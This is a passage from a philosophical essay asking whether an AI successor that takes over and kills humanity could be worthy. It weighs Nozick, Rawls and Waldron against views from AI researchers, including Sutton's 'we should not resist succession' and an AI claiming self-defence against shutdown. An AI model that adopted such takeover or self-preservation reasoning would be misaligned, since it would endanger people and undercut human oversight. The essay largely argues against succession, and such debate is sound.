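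Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection with numbers. He imagined a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold 1,000, including his own. An AI aligned with humans would give each of the 1,000 equal weight, so his values would get a thousandth of the weight. An unaligned AI with 1,000 sets drawn at random from the million would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including his, so on average his values would get a millionth of the weight. The same argument works for utilitarianism, since some humans are utilitarians.

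Barnett answered that the next generation of humans could also have different values, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Shah replied that he has much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI. The toy model does assume that the AI's values are a random draw, which Barnett denies by pointing to training on human data. But his reply also shows how little support there is for treating the two futures as equally good, because not knowing which is better is different from knowing that they are about the same.

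Other critics said that an aligned AI would keep options open, since people could still give control to a different kind of mind later. Barnett thinks this favours human values arbitrarily, because everyone alive now will be replaced anyway, even if only by their children. He thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he doesn't think this would be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

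That comparison may make sense for someone deciding whether to build AI at all, but it doesn't justify killing people once a successor has power. The successor could spare them and very likely cure ageing too, so anyone it killed would lose the longer, healthier life its medicine could have given them.

The third perspective also relies on this medicine. In a later debate, Barnett supposed that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction. If AI could otherwise have prevented the roughly 68 million deaths that occur each year, the pause would lead to about 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, and would lower the extinction risk by one percentage point. His critic agreed that a pause would not be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives didn't count, but expected a larger reduction. Barnett's calculation also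 assumes that the medical benefits would begin immediately and reach everyone.

Barnett's one-in-three figure comes from the economist Chad Jones, in whose model a risk that high is acceptable if people's satisfaction keeps rising with the logarithm of their wealth. If satisfaction levels off sooner, the acceptable risk is much lower, except where AI also lengthens lives. In either case, people accept the risk in the hope of surviving. A successor that deliberately killed them would be the outcome they hoped to avoid, so it could be called worthy only from Barnett's first perspective.

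### Would special concern survive reflection?

Even a successor that began with special concern for existing people might come to see that concern as an arbitrary bias. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this possibility in the 2023 exchange about kindness. He doubted that concern for existing weak beings would survive once a mind had reflected on its values and removed any bias towards the status quo. He thought that he himself would, more likely than not, stop favoring beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over beings who could have been alive and seemed more worth caring about. An AI that cared about something human-like might similarly prefer an idealized version of it to existing humans.

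Christiano replied that this, if right, is a claim about what happens when humans think for a long time and has little to do with AI in particular. He didn't believe that humanity, given time to reflect, would give up 99% of its kindness to existing beings in favour of utilitarian optimization. He also expected ordinary people to be sceptical of anyone who said it would.

Habryka objected to the word "utilitarian". He meant that his own instinct towards kindness, worked out more fully, might no longer be directed at the beings who currently exist, not that people would sacrifice kindness for some other goal. He wasn't sure what it means for a rat to want something, and an AI might find human wants just as unclear. The idea of kindness could be worked out in thousands or even millions of different ways, and he expected to dislike many of the results, including some that other humans would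 reach.

Christiano allowed that "impartial" might be a more charitable word, but thought "utilitarian" fairly described how the minds Habryka expected would differ from ordinary people trying to be nice. He argued that impartiality between creatures that exist and those that don't yet exist is one of utilitarianism's main features and very rare elsewhere, as is a maximizing attitude that won't leave even a trillionth of the available resources to those already here.

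Habryka replied that someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people stopped thinking of the world in terms of gods, and they don't feel that they became harsh or gave up part of their values by doing so. He expected future minds to look back in the same way on the idea of respecting the preferences of existing weak agents, since "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" could all turn out to be confused concepts.

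The analogy to sacrifices to gods is weaker than it looks, because people stopped making them largely when they stopped believing in gods, and reflection won't show that the eight billion people alive today don't exist. Reflection might show that "what they want" has no single precise meaning. But as another participant suggested, some options will be good on most of its possible meanings, and leaving people alive is an obvious candidate. One participant thought he might, after reflection, agree to end spare copies of himself to free up resources, but only because he already endorses such a choice. He would still want to keep alive people who prefer to go on living.

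Christiano's answer doesn't settle what an AI would conclude, though. If few humans are impartial between actual and possible beings, that is some evidence that reflection doesn't usually lead to impartiality. But few humans have reflected for as long as a successor could, and those who have thought hardest about population ethics include a fair number of utilitarians. His point is most useful for judging a successor. People don't have to regard a view as wiser than their own just because a very capable mind reached it after long thought.

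### A successor that kills out of benevolence

Suppose a successor cares equally about everyone who exists or could exist, and it kills the people now alive because it correctly expects that this will allow 1.7 × 10²⁰ more good lives. On the total view, the successor is worthy and has done what it should. Some who disagree will say that killing innocent people is wrong no matter how much good comes of it. But there are also reasons to doubt that the successor is worthy even if only outcomes matter.

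A successor that killed existing humans for the sake of new beings would have to be right that those beings are conscious, that their lives are good, and that welfare can simply be added up. If it were wrong about any of these, it would have killed everyone for nothing. A successor that could easily wait would therefore be reckless to kill people straight away.

Another consideration is what kind of civilization the successor would build. If it replaced humans because other minds could turn resources into welfare more efficiently, it would have the same reason to replace its own citizens as soon as it could design a slightly more efficient mind. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds can be deleted and immediately replaced by a newer edition, and that economic pressure could make this very common. In a civilization run strictly on the total view, everyone would be kept only until there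 was a better use for their hardware. Defenders of the total view can reply that the total already includes any distress this causes, and that minds could be designed not to object to being replaced. That is consistent, but many people who imagined a magnificent future were probably picturing inhabitants who were safe in it.

Whether humans should prefer a successor that kills them but goes on to do great good also depends on the alternative. If the alternative is an otherwise identical successor that waits a month and spares everyone, choosing the one that kills means valuing that month, one part in 60 billion of the future, above the lives of everyone alive. Only a very strict adherent of the total view would do that. If the alternative is that humans die anyway and nothing comes after them, many more people could prefer the successor that kills, without thinking that it had acted well.

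## Does killing humans wrong them in a way that later good cannot repair?

If we judge outcomes only by adding up welfare, a large enough gain can outweigh eight billion deaths. Many people would object that killing someone also wrongs that person, whatever it does to the total. If a man murders his uncle for an inheritance and gives the money to a hospital, he may save hundreds of lives, but this does nothing for his uncle. On this view, a successor that killed humanity and then built something magnificent would have wronged the people it killed in much the same way.

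### Why gains to others may not justify killing

The philosopher Robert Nozick gives the best-known account of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguishes an agent's goals from the constraints on how it may pursue them. An agent that respects constraints first rules out every action that would violate somebody's rights, then chooses the remaining action that best serves its goals.

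Someone could care a great deal about rights without accepting constraints, by aiming to minimize violations overall. Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights". He imagines a mob killing and burning its way through part of a town, and an official who could help calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Punishing the man would reduce violations overall, but a constraint against violating rights rules it out because it would violate his.

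An AI that wanted only to minimize killings might decide to kill everyone now. If people went on murdering half a million of one another every year, within 16,000 years there would be as many victims as there are people alive today. An AI that treated the rule against killing as a constraint would have to prevent murders some other way.

Nozick argues that refusing to commit one violation can be rational even when refusing leads to many more, because people are separate. We often accept a sacrifice for our own later benefit, as when we go to the dentist. But when some people are harmed so that others gain more, no larger being feels both the pain and the relief. The person who is harmed gets nothing back for the sacrifice and has only one life.

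John Rawls (1999) makes a similar complaint in *A Theory of Justice*. He thinks the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism is to imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own and satisfies as many of them as possible. A person could sensibly run their own life this way, but applying the method to everybody treats them all as a single person. On this view, a successor that weighs eight billion deaths against 1.7 × 10²⁰ new lives reasons as if the same person bore the loss and later received the gain.

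An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) replies that nobody needs to believe in such a being. It is enough to believe, as most people do, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one. This is a good reply about which outcomes are better, but someone can agree that the world with the new hospital is better and still deny that the nephew was entitled to bring it about by murder. Defenders of constraints therefore have to hold not only that people are separate but also that this limits what others may do to them, which a utilitarian will deny.

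### From a wrong to a disqualifier

If killing wrongs people in this way, it might make a successor unworthy whatever else is good about it. The argument has four steps:

- Killing people who pose no threat and have not consented wrongs them.
- Benefits to others do not compensate the dead or cancel the wrong.
- An agent willing to wrong people in this way is unfit to hold power over them.
- Humans should not accept a successor that is unfit to hold power over them.

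On Nozick's view, an AI that kills humans can wrong them even if it never agreed to a rule against killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that these rights exist before any social contract and constrain everyone even without one. Someone who thinks morality is only a bargain for mutual advantage would disagree, since a secure successor has little to gain from bargaining with humans. But that person would also have to accept that adults owe nothing to orphaned infants who have nothing to offer them. An AI that could not act on moral reasons at all might wrong nobody by killing, just as a flood wrongs nobody, but that inability would count against it as a worthy successor.

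The AI might also claim self-defence, because humans could switch it off or build a rival. Nozick allows force against a threat even when the person who poses it is innocent, though he leaves open exactly what you may do. In his example, someone throws a man down a well at you, and you can save yourself only by disintegrating him with a ray gun as he falls. But while perhaps a few thousand people could threaten an AI during a takeover, billions of others, including every child, would be bystanders. The plea is also weaker if the AI started the fight, just as a burglar who shoots a householder can't claim self-defence.

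If an AI boiled the oceans to cool its computers, the human deaths would be a side effect rather than a means to its goal. Some moral theories treat foreseen side effects more leniently than intended harm, but usually only if the harm is unavoidable and proportionate to the good. A factory owner who knowingly poisons a town to save money on filters can't excuse himself by saying he didn't intend the deaths.

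The argument supports a right not to be killed more clearly than a right to be helped. Many people who accept a strict duty not to kill think the duty to help is weaker, and some think that withholding help violates no rights. But a successor that took all the sunlight would do more than withhold help, because people already depended on it to live.

### When the stakes are astronomical

Constraints are easiest to accept when the good at stake is modest. In a footnote, Nozick says he largely hopes to avoid the question of whether they still hold when breaking one would prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Rawls, who also gives rights priority over total welfare, calls any ethical doctrine that ignores consequences "irrational, crazy". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses Nozick of starting with the claim that constraints hold to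 some extent and sliding into the claim that they hold entirely.

A constraint against killing might stop applying above some threshold. For example, it might permit killing one innocent person only if this would save at least a million others. A successor that killed everyone to avoid a month's delay would gain about 20 billion possible lives for each person it killed, which is 20,000 times the threshold if possible lives count towards it. Almost everything such a successor does affects possible lives on this scale, so a rule that protects people well in human affairs would hardly restrain it.

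Raising the threshold to 100 billion would rule out the killing in this example, but only until somebody produced a higher estimate of the number of future lives. It makes more sense to ask what kind of stakes can override a constraint. The usual exceptions are emergencies, in which people will suffer or die unless someone does something terrible. If the successor waits a month, nobody suffers or dies. Slightly fewer people will exist in the future, but those who never exist cannot miss the lives they would have had. The successor can also get almost everything it wants by waiting.

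The question would be much harder in a real emergency, such as one in which a hostile AI is about to torture trillions of conscious minds and the only way to stop it would also kill everyone on Earth. Many people who believe in constraints would allow the killing, while others would say there is no right choice. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* explores absolute prohibitions without suggesting that they account for all of ethics. The course notes *Nagel's absolutism* describe what he calls "moral blind alleys", in which a person does wrong either by breaking the prohibition or by keeping it and letting very great harm happen. A successor that had killed in a blind alley would have wronged its victims, but it might still be the best guardian the survivors could find.

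A rule against killing must also allow some risk, because forbidding every action that might kill someone would forbid nearly everything. If a successor's factories had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be eight, and people already accept far more deaths than that to have roads. The disqualifier is therefore most defensible for a successor that knowingly kills people when it could spare them and give up very little.

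### The act, the agent and the world

Almost anyone might kill if enough were at stake, so a willingness to kill in extreme circumstances can't by itself make an agent unfit for power. Its fitness depends on how little it would kill for. If a guardian were building a billion-dollar hospital, one part in 60 billion of the budget would be less than two cents. Nobody would leave a child with a guardian who would kill to save that amount, however good the hospital. The people deciding whether to accept the successor are in the child's position, because they are the ones it would kill.

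This reasoning gives grounds to condemn the agent, but not everything the agent brings about. In several cases, the verdicts on the act, the agent and the resulting world differ.

| Case | The act | The agent | The resulting world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure AI kills everyone for a month's head start, then builds a happy civilization | Wrong | Bad | Good |
| An AI misjudges its factories' effect on the climate, kills everyone, then builds a happy civilization | Perhaps negligent | Incompetent, though perhaps well-meaning | Good |
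| An AI supports humans only because of a rule its builders locked in, and fills the galaxy with misery | No wrong to humans, a terrible one to others | Bad | Bad |
| An AI kills a million people because nothing else would save everyone else | Disputed | Possibly good | Better than the alternative |

A worthy successor must take over in an acceptable way as well as build a good civilization. In the first case, the killing is part of the takeover, so people who take moral constraints seriously can call that successor unworthy even if they agree that it builds a good civilization. Someone who judges only by the resulting world would have to call it worthy.

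### A happy civilization with a murderous founder

To see how far the founding wrong extends, suppose the AI in the first case kills everyone in a single week. Ten thousand years later, its civilization consists of minds that it and its successors designed from scratch, and these minds are wise, happy and kind to weaker beings. None of them took part in the killing, and they have only just learned that their civilization began with it.

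The later minds owe their existence to the killing, because different minds would probably have existed if the founder had waited a month. Lukas Meyer discusses a related puzzle about the descendants of people who suffered historical injustices. If those descendants would never have been born without the injustice, it is hard to say how it made them worse off. When everyone has been killed, the victims have no living descendants, so the puzzle applies only to the minds that benefited.

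The closest human comparison is with countries that began in conquest. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave an influential account of them in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). He restates it in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), where he considers whether it could ever apply to Israeli settlements in the Occupied Territories. He writes as a descendant of settlers on New Zealand's South Island, most of which the British acquired from the Ngai Tahu, a Maori tribe, for just over £14,750.

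Waldron's main example is a plain with enough waterholes for every group that lives there. Out of greed, one group forces its way into another's waterhole, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole nearby. The intruders now need the water to survive, so justice requires the owners to share it. Waldron says the change in circumstances has *superseded* the injustice, meaning that the same use of the waterhole that was unjust before the drought is now just.

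The invasion itself can help bring about this change. If the intruders had stayed at home, they might have been able to reach another waterhole, but now their infant children would die on the way. The children did nothing wrong, so they have a claim to the water even though their parents' crime brought them there. New Zealand's population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and Waldron argues that most of its people have nowhere else to go.

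The minds in the example resemble those children. They need energy, they have nowhere else to live, and they killed nobody. If explorers found a few thousand frozen humans and revived them, justice would require the civilization to share what it has with them, but probably not to give them everything and switch itself off. The founding wrong does not make the descendants bad or their lives less valuable.

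But supersession applies to who may now use the water or the land. The drought makes it just for the intruders to stay, but it can't justify any killing they did on the way in. In Waldron's examples, someone is also left to share with, and he says that apologies are due and that the victims' descendants may deserve at least symbolic compensation. An AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to claim a share or accept an apology. Waldron admits that even successful ethnic cleansing can change what justice later requires, which he finds perhaps distressing. Extinction is the extreme case, since no owners would be left to dispute the land.

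Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, helps explain why later good can't repair the wrong. He distinguishes restitution, such as returning stolen land, from reparation, which wrongdoers owe to the people they injured. In his example, one group takes another's resources, and a third group later makes up the loss. The victims no longer lack anything, but the thieves still owe them reparation. This might include an apology as well as material help, because the theft treated the victims as less than equals.

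Suppose the happy civilization breeds a billion new humans from stored cells and gives them a lovely planet. That might be very good, but it would not compensate the people who died, and the minds doing it would not be the ones who killed them. Garner (2024), in *A troubled inheritance*, describes the general difficulty as working out who owes what to whom without blaming children for their parents' sins. In this case, compensation would be impossible because the people owed it are dead.

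An AI's civilization is harder to excuse than a country founded by human conquest, because the killer might still rule it ten thousand years later. Conquerors die, and within a century or so their country belongs to people who had no part in the conquest. The AI's citizens could be living under the killer, which might one day replace them too. A copy that the AI made a minute after the killing remembers deciding on it and has the same values, so it has little claim to the innocence of a conqueror's child. A mind with a new design and no part in the decision has a much stronger claim to innocence.

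Waldron also considers the worry that supersession rewards injustice, since wrongdoers might hope their crimes will become legitimate if they hold out long enough. He replies that people should still avoid or stop unjust acts, and that the chance of a just situation later is "not even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving the injustice alone. He also rejects denying justice to later generations to deter future crimes. Similarly, the happiness of an AI's distant descendants would be a reason to treat them well if they existed, but it would not permit anyone to kill humanity to produce them.

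### What the builders would be responsible for

People who gave an AI power while expecting it to kill everyone would share responsibility for the deaths, even if they hoped only for the civilization that came afterwards. How they would share it depends partly on whether the AI can choose not to kill. If it can't, it resembles the falling man in the example of the well, who is an innocent threat because someone else threw him, and the builders resemble the person who threw him. If it can, it is responsible too, but that doesn't excuse the builders, any more than a murderer's guilt excuses a friend who gave him a gun knowing what he would do with it.

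Large organizations make this responsibility hard to feel. Nagel observes in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* that crimes committed through political, military and economic institutions often don't seem fully attributable to the individuals who commit them. An engineer who improved one part of an AI's training program might say the same about deaths the AI caused. But even if 5,000 people shared responsibility for eight billion deaths equally, each would be responsible for 1.6 million. Responsibility may not divide this way, since two people who plan a murder together are each guilty of the whole murder.

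Builders who are willing to die can give up only their own lives, so their willingness doesn't solve the problem. That is true of the researcher at the New York gathering who thought it acceptable for no humans to survive. A majority vote to accept a murderous successor wouldn't waive the rights of those who voted against it, or of children too young to vote.

Builders are more likely to foresee a risk that their AI will kill people than a certainty, and they may argue that someone else will take a worse risk if they hold back. Suppose a rival is about to release an AI that would certainly kill everyone, and the only way to stop it is to release another that has a 50% chance of sparing everyone. Releasing the second AI would raise each person's chance of survival from zero to 50%. It wouldn't sacrifice one group for another, so the objection about separate persons would be much weaker, and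 it would be reasonable for each person to consent.

That defence works only if the rival's AI is coming and there is no safer way to stop it. Builders have a strong incentive to believe both, particularly if they would profit from being first. If every company reasons this way, together they might create the danger that each cites as its excuse. An engineer who isn't sure the defence holds can also refuse to continue and warn others, an option nobody has after a handover. On Waldron's view, people should stop an attempted injustice, so those who could prevent the handover would have a duty to try, even if they had no part in building the AI.

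### If humanity is going to die out anyway

The builders' moral position is quite different if something other than the successor kills people. Lavazza and Vilaça argue in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that people should try to prevent human extinction. But if runaway climate change or incurable viruses were about to end the species, they think it would be worth creating artificial successors to preserve some of that value.

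Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, an idea they take from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to replace her dying daughter with a robot. An algorithm would choose whom to copy and which traits to keep, since people would probably never agree. The robots might not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of humanity's value, because they could behave morally and perhaps restart biological life.

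Creating such robots would violate no constraint against killing. But the idea that humanity's value is absolute only weakly supports such a constraint. If what matters is a value that humans pass on to their heirs, an AI might claim to have honoured it by killing everyone and making excellent copies. A right not to be killed doesn't pass to an heir, so Josie, the girl in the novel, would have the same complaint against someone who murdered her whether or not a robot had learned to laugh like her.

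Lavazza and Vilaça come close to this problem when they suggest that a superintelligent AI that replaced humanity could itself be a "super-successor", since it would contain much of what humans have been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and whose descendants included both good and bad people. The comparison is useful because it lets us judge Cain separately from his descendants, but it gives Abel no reason to accept his own murder.

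In his reply to Lavazza and Vilaça, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler objects that such an AI is unlikely to be a good successor even by their standards. In the usual scenarios, it is a powerful and probably unconscious tool that pursues a goal in a perverse way, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Its designers would have built it to be useful, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want.

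Erler also worries that they accept extinction too quickly, and that the effort might be better spent on preventing it. They had suggested that a network of artificial successors might stop a rogue AI. He replies that if people could build friendly AIs capable of this, they would expect those AIs to stop the rogue AI before it killed everyone. He grants that planning only for success would be irresponsible, so some insurance may be sensible. But he doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. Few people would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even if they wrote great novels in that state, particularly if nobody would be awake to read them.

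He thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, and strongest if existing people could survive by becoming them. Erler calls this "benign" extinction, because the species would disappear but the individuals would not, whereas in a "malignant" extinction they die. Whether a person could survive such a change is disputed. That uncertainty matters much more if a successor imposes the change than if people choose it for themselves, because a successor that was wrong about survival would have killed everyone who had refused.

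## Is it prejudice for humans to insist on their own good treatment?

Everyone who insists that a successor must treat humans well is human, so they may only be taking their own side. Critics call this speciesism, a word the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in the 1970s for giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who argues against replacing humanity, says the most common objection she hears is that her definition of value is "so arbitrary as to stipulate that biological meat-humans are necessary". Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Faggella describing a kind of being "that is above man as man is above rodents".

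Few people in this debate claim that only biological humans can have value, and that claim would be hard to defend. Christiano thinks both sides could want morally valuable AIs to fill the universe eventually, and that they disagree about which AIs to build and whether to keep the option of thinking for longer first. Opposing speciesism doesn't excuse a successor that kills people. Singer's principle is that equal interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them, so a human's interest in staying alive still counts.

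Another version of the charge is that people condemn AIs before they know anything about them. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that low expectations of unaligned AIs often come from a "stereotyped image", usually the paperclip maximizer. Rejecting every possible AI successor because of that image would be prejudice in the ordinary sense. But the demand for good treatment rules out a successor because of what it does to people, and it would equally rule out humans who took over the world and killed everyone else.

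### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has defended succession for more than a decade. In a 2015 talk, he asked whether, if everything fails and AI kills us all, it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In 2023, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

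On their own, these remarks sound indifferent to people, but Sutton also talks about how humans and AIs might live together. He compares AIs to children, whom parents guide and teach, and who eventually "grow into their own beings". In a speech covered by BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he urged people to approach AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also called for "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he challenged the prevailing view of what goals AI systems should have. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he thinks fear of AI is exaggerated and that some organizations and people stoke it because they benefit.

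In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AIs, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority or shared view governs humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. This prediction doesn't show that succession would be good, which Sutton treats as a separate matter. He says people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

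According to Christiano, Sutton also complains that the alternative is a society of enslaved AIs. If AIs have interests, people who want them to serve human wishes forever are proposing something they would condemn if anyone did it to humans. Someone could accept this and still require a successor to spare people, because freeing AIs from servitude doesn't require letting them kill humans.

Sutton's comparisons support the requirement more than they undermine it. Parents may hope that their children will surpass them, but they can still object to a child who murders them for an inheritance. Killing humans would also be incompatible with cooperating with them. However, cooperation for mutual benefit protects humans only while they have something to offer, and a successor may soon need nothing from them. The family comparison may also be too generous to AI. Christiano thinks it would be just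 as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of its own strange version of profit. It would not be prejudiced for humans to refuse to hand the universe over to such a company.

### Preferring one's own kind

One defence is to admit that the demand is partial to humans but deny that this makes it wrong. Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required humans. She opposes replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder, happier people could replace them. She doesn't think strangers should prefer her family to their own.

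Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement of humanity, provided that each generation endorses the next and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. For contrast, she imagines chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She objects even though no chimp is killed, so her preference covers the continuation of humanity as well as the survival of people alive now.

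A reader of one essay against successionism said he felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of posthuman AIs, but he did want to go on living himself. So someone with no loyalty to the species can still insist that a successor spare existing people.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this kind of partiality in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006. He argues that humans can put humans first because humans are important to them, without believing that humans have any cosmic importance. The universe, he says, has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it.

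Williams also thinks the comparison with racism fails. Racists rarely offer "he's white" as a reason by itself. They usually add claims about other people's intelligence or character, and those claims are false. But people openly treat "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone, and that reason doesn't depend on any false belief about other species.

One of Williams's examples comes close to the case of a benevolent successor. Fair-minded, far-sighted aliens study humanity and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are removed. He thinks that if someone defended the aliens' plan on these grounds, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

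The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a different kind of support in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argues that people have reason to keep particular valuable things, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would discard a painting whenever a more valuable one could take its place. This overlooks that people value the painting itself. Cohen's bias towards what exists is not absolute, and it doesn't extend to injustice, which has no value to conserve.

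He distinguishes personal value from particular value. He was fond of a pencil eraser he had used for decades, but he didn't expect anyone else to care about it, so its value was personal. Panickssery's preference for her family is similar. A fine old building can have particular value, which gives anyone who recognizes it a reason to keep the building. An AI might not share our affection for ourselves, but it could see particular value in existing humans.

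How much protection this gives depends on how strong the bias is. An essay against successionism mocks the idea of replacing forests with plastic plants that score higher on every quality people say they like. One reader answered that a better forest would have living trees as tall as redwoods, some bearing peaches, with fireflies, wolves that never attack people, and no ticks. He would happily replace some of the poorer forests with it, but not every forest. That seems reasonable for forests, which have no wish to stay as they are. For people, though, a bias of fixed strength has the same weakness as slight concern of fixed strength, because a successor that could gain enough stars by overriding it would do so.

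Critics of partiality have also questioned where the preference for humans comes from. Panickssery says hers is hardwired by biology. One reader replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and he works hard to suppress it. Another reader defended her, saying that old aggressive instincts interfere with our other aims, whereas people can keep their preference for humans without giving up much else. The first reader disagreed because he also wanted more joy and more kinds of minds in the world, and a world reserved for humans might have less of both. Evolution doesn't make a preference right or wrong, so people have to decide whether they still endorse it after thinking about what it would exclude.

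Partiality has limits even within families. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child for its kidneys. Humans who ask to be left alive are well within those limits, though they would exceed them if they kept a trillion suffering AIs at work to become slightly richer.

The most serious difficulty is that an AI could also be partial to its own side. One reader asked why, if humans may protect their territory without justifying themselves, AIs shouldn't claim the entire reachable universe on the same grounds. Partiality gives humans a good reason to refuse to build a successor that would kill them, but it gives the successor no reason to spare them once it has taken over. Such a reason has to come from a principle that applies to the successor as well. Panickssery suggests a starting point when she says that people who prefer different families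 can still agree on a right to prefer one's own.

### A rule for all weaker beings

The second defence turns the demand into a general rule. Under this rule, anyone who gains power over weaker beings that already exist must give some weight to what they want, and must not, for a small gain, kill them or take what they need to live. The rule doesn't mention humans. If intelligent octopuses had built the AI, the rule would protect the octopuses. It would also protect AIs from humans as long as humans are stronger, and a successor's citizens from anything more powerful that came later.

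A general rule must still specify which beings it covers. If it covered bacteria, nobody could take antibiotics, so it presumably covers beings whose lives can go well or badly for them. That probably includes chickens and may include some insects and some AIs. The rule also favours beings that exist over beings that could exist. One of Panickssery's readers objected to this kind of priority, saying that he is very glad to exist and that similar beings would be glad too if somebody created them. But people can accept the rule without holding a strong person-affecting view. They only need to believe, as most people do, that killing someone is worse than failing to create someone.

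It can be hard to say what respect for weaker beings involves. Some people want to protect wild ecosystems, while others would dismantle them because so many of the animals in them suffer. More resources wouldn't settle the disagreement, because each side objects to what the other would do with its share. A successor could at least ask humans how they want to be treated.

### Would humans pass the same test?

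Humans already have power over many weaker beings and have often treated them badly. The table lists three kinds of treatment and what would happen to people if a successor copied each one.

| Weaker beings | Common human treatment | A successor that copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Farm animals | Breeding them in confinement and killing them young for food | Would breed people for use and kill them when convenient |
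| Endangered species | Protecting a breeding population, sometimes by culling other animals | Would keep some humans alive and feel free to kill the rest |
| AIs that may have interests | Copying, retraining and deleting them as needed | Would rewrite people until they did as it wished |

Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, or about ten for every person. But they would give up far more by stopping than a successor would by sparing humanity. Suppose each person would need $100 a year to make up for losing meat. The total would be $800 billion, a little under 1% of world output. The share that a secure successor might have to give up is a billionth, which is about eight million times smaller. A species that won't sacrifice 1% for others can consistently ask another to sacrifice a billionth, as long as it would sacrifice a billionth itself.

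Humans don't always treat other animals well, even when doing so would cost little. The egg industry kills roughly seven billion newly hatched male chicks a year because they will never lay eggs. Farmers can avoid this by identifying the sex of a chick before it hatches, which adds only a cent or so to the price of an egg. Germany and France have banned the killing, but most countries still allow it.

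People's wish to save endangered species is more encouraging, but it differs from the concern the rule describes. Conservationists sometimes kill thousands of rats or goats to protect a rare bird. A successor with similar values might preserve humanity by keeping a healthy population in a reserve, without caring much what happened to any particular person. Most people now alive would benefit very little from that.

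The treatment of AIs is the most awkward case, because an AI might cite it against the people asking for mercy. In Patel's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano says there is a significant chance that people will eventually build AIs whose mistreatment would be a very big deal. He is unsure enough that he wouldn't completely dismiss the idea for the systems of the time. If GPT-4 were a person, he says, society would include billions of copies that can't own property, do whatever humans want, and get altered whenever they do something humans dislike. He says this would be "a rough world" no matter how good people are at alignment.

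Christiano most dislikes companies saying that AIs are people who should be free to do as they like, while running what he calls a "crazy slave trade" in them to make money. He shares much of Sutton's complaint, but concludes that a developer should stop if it finds it is building beings that would rather rebel. In his view, nobody should create a trillion such beings and then have to choose between holding them down and letting them take over. He would prefer tools more like calculators, which help people think but have no interests of their own.

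That option answers Sutton's dilemma only if people can take it. In "AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment", Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue that once people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both endangering humans and mistreating the AIs. For example, developers may want to watch an AI constantly, confine it, deceive it in tests and change what it cares about, and each of these would seriously wrong a person. Bradley and Saad agree that the most obvious way to avoid the problem is not to create such AIs, but they think this may be unrealistic and that the chance to do it may not last.

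So humans partly fail their own test, but this doesn't mean that they may be killed. A thief still has a right not to be robbed. The eight billion people a successor might kill also include infants and people who have never eaten meat or trained an AI. Killing them wouldn't compensate any of the animals that humans have harmed. A successor that killed humans because they kill weaker beings for trivial reasons would be doing the same thing to them.

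Humans who mistreat others may lose the standing to complain if an AI mistreats them. In "Casting the First Stone", a 2006 essay about who may condemn terrorists, Cohen argues that critics who do the same thing themselves can lose the right to condemn others, even if what they say is true. A factory farmer, for example, is badly placed to lecture an AI about mercy, though his children could still object. The AI would also have to admit that the farmer was right, even if it noticed his hypocrisy.

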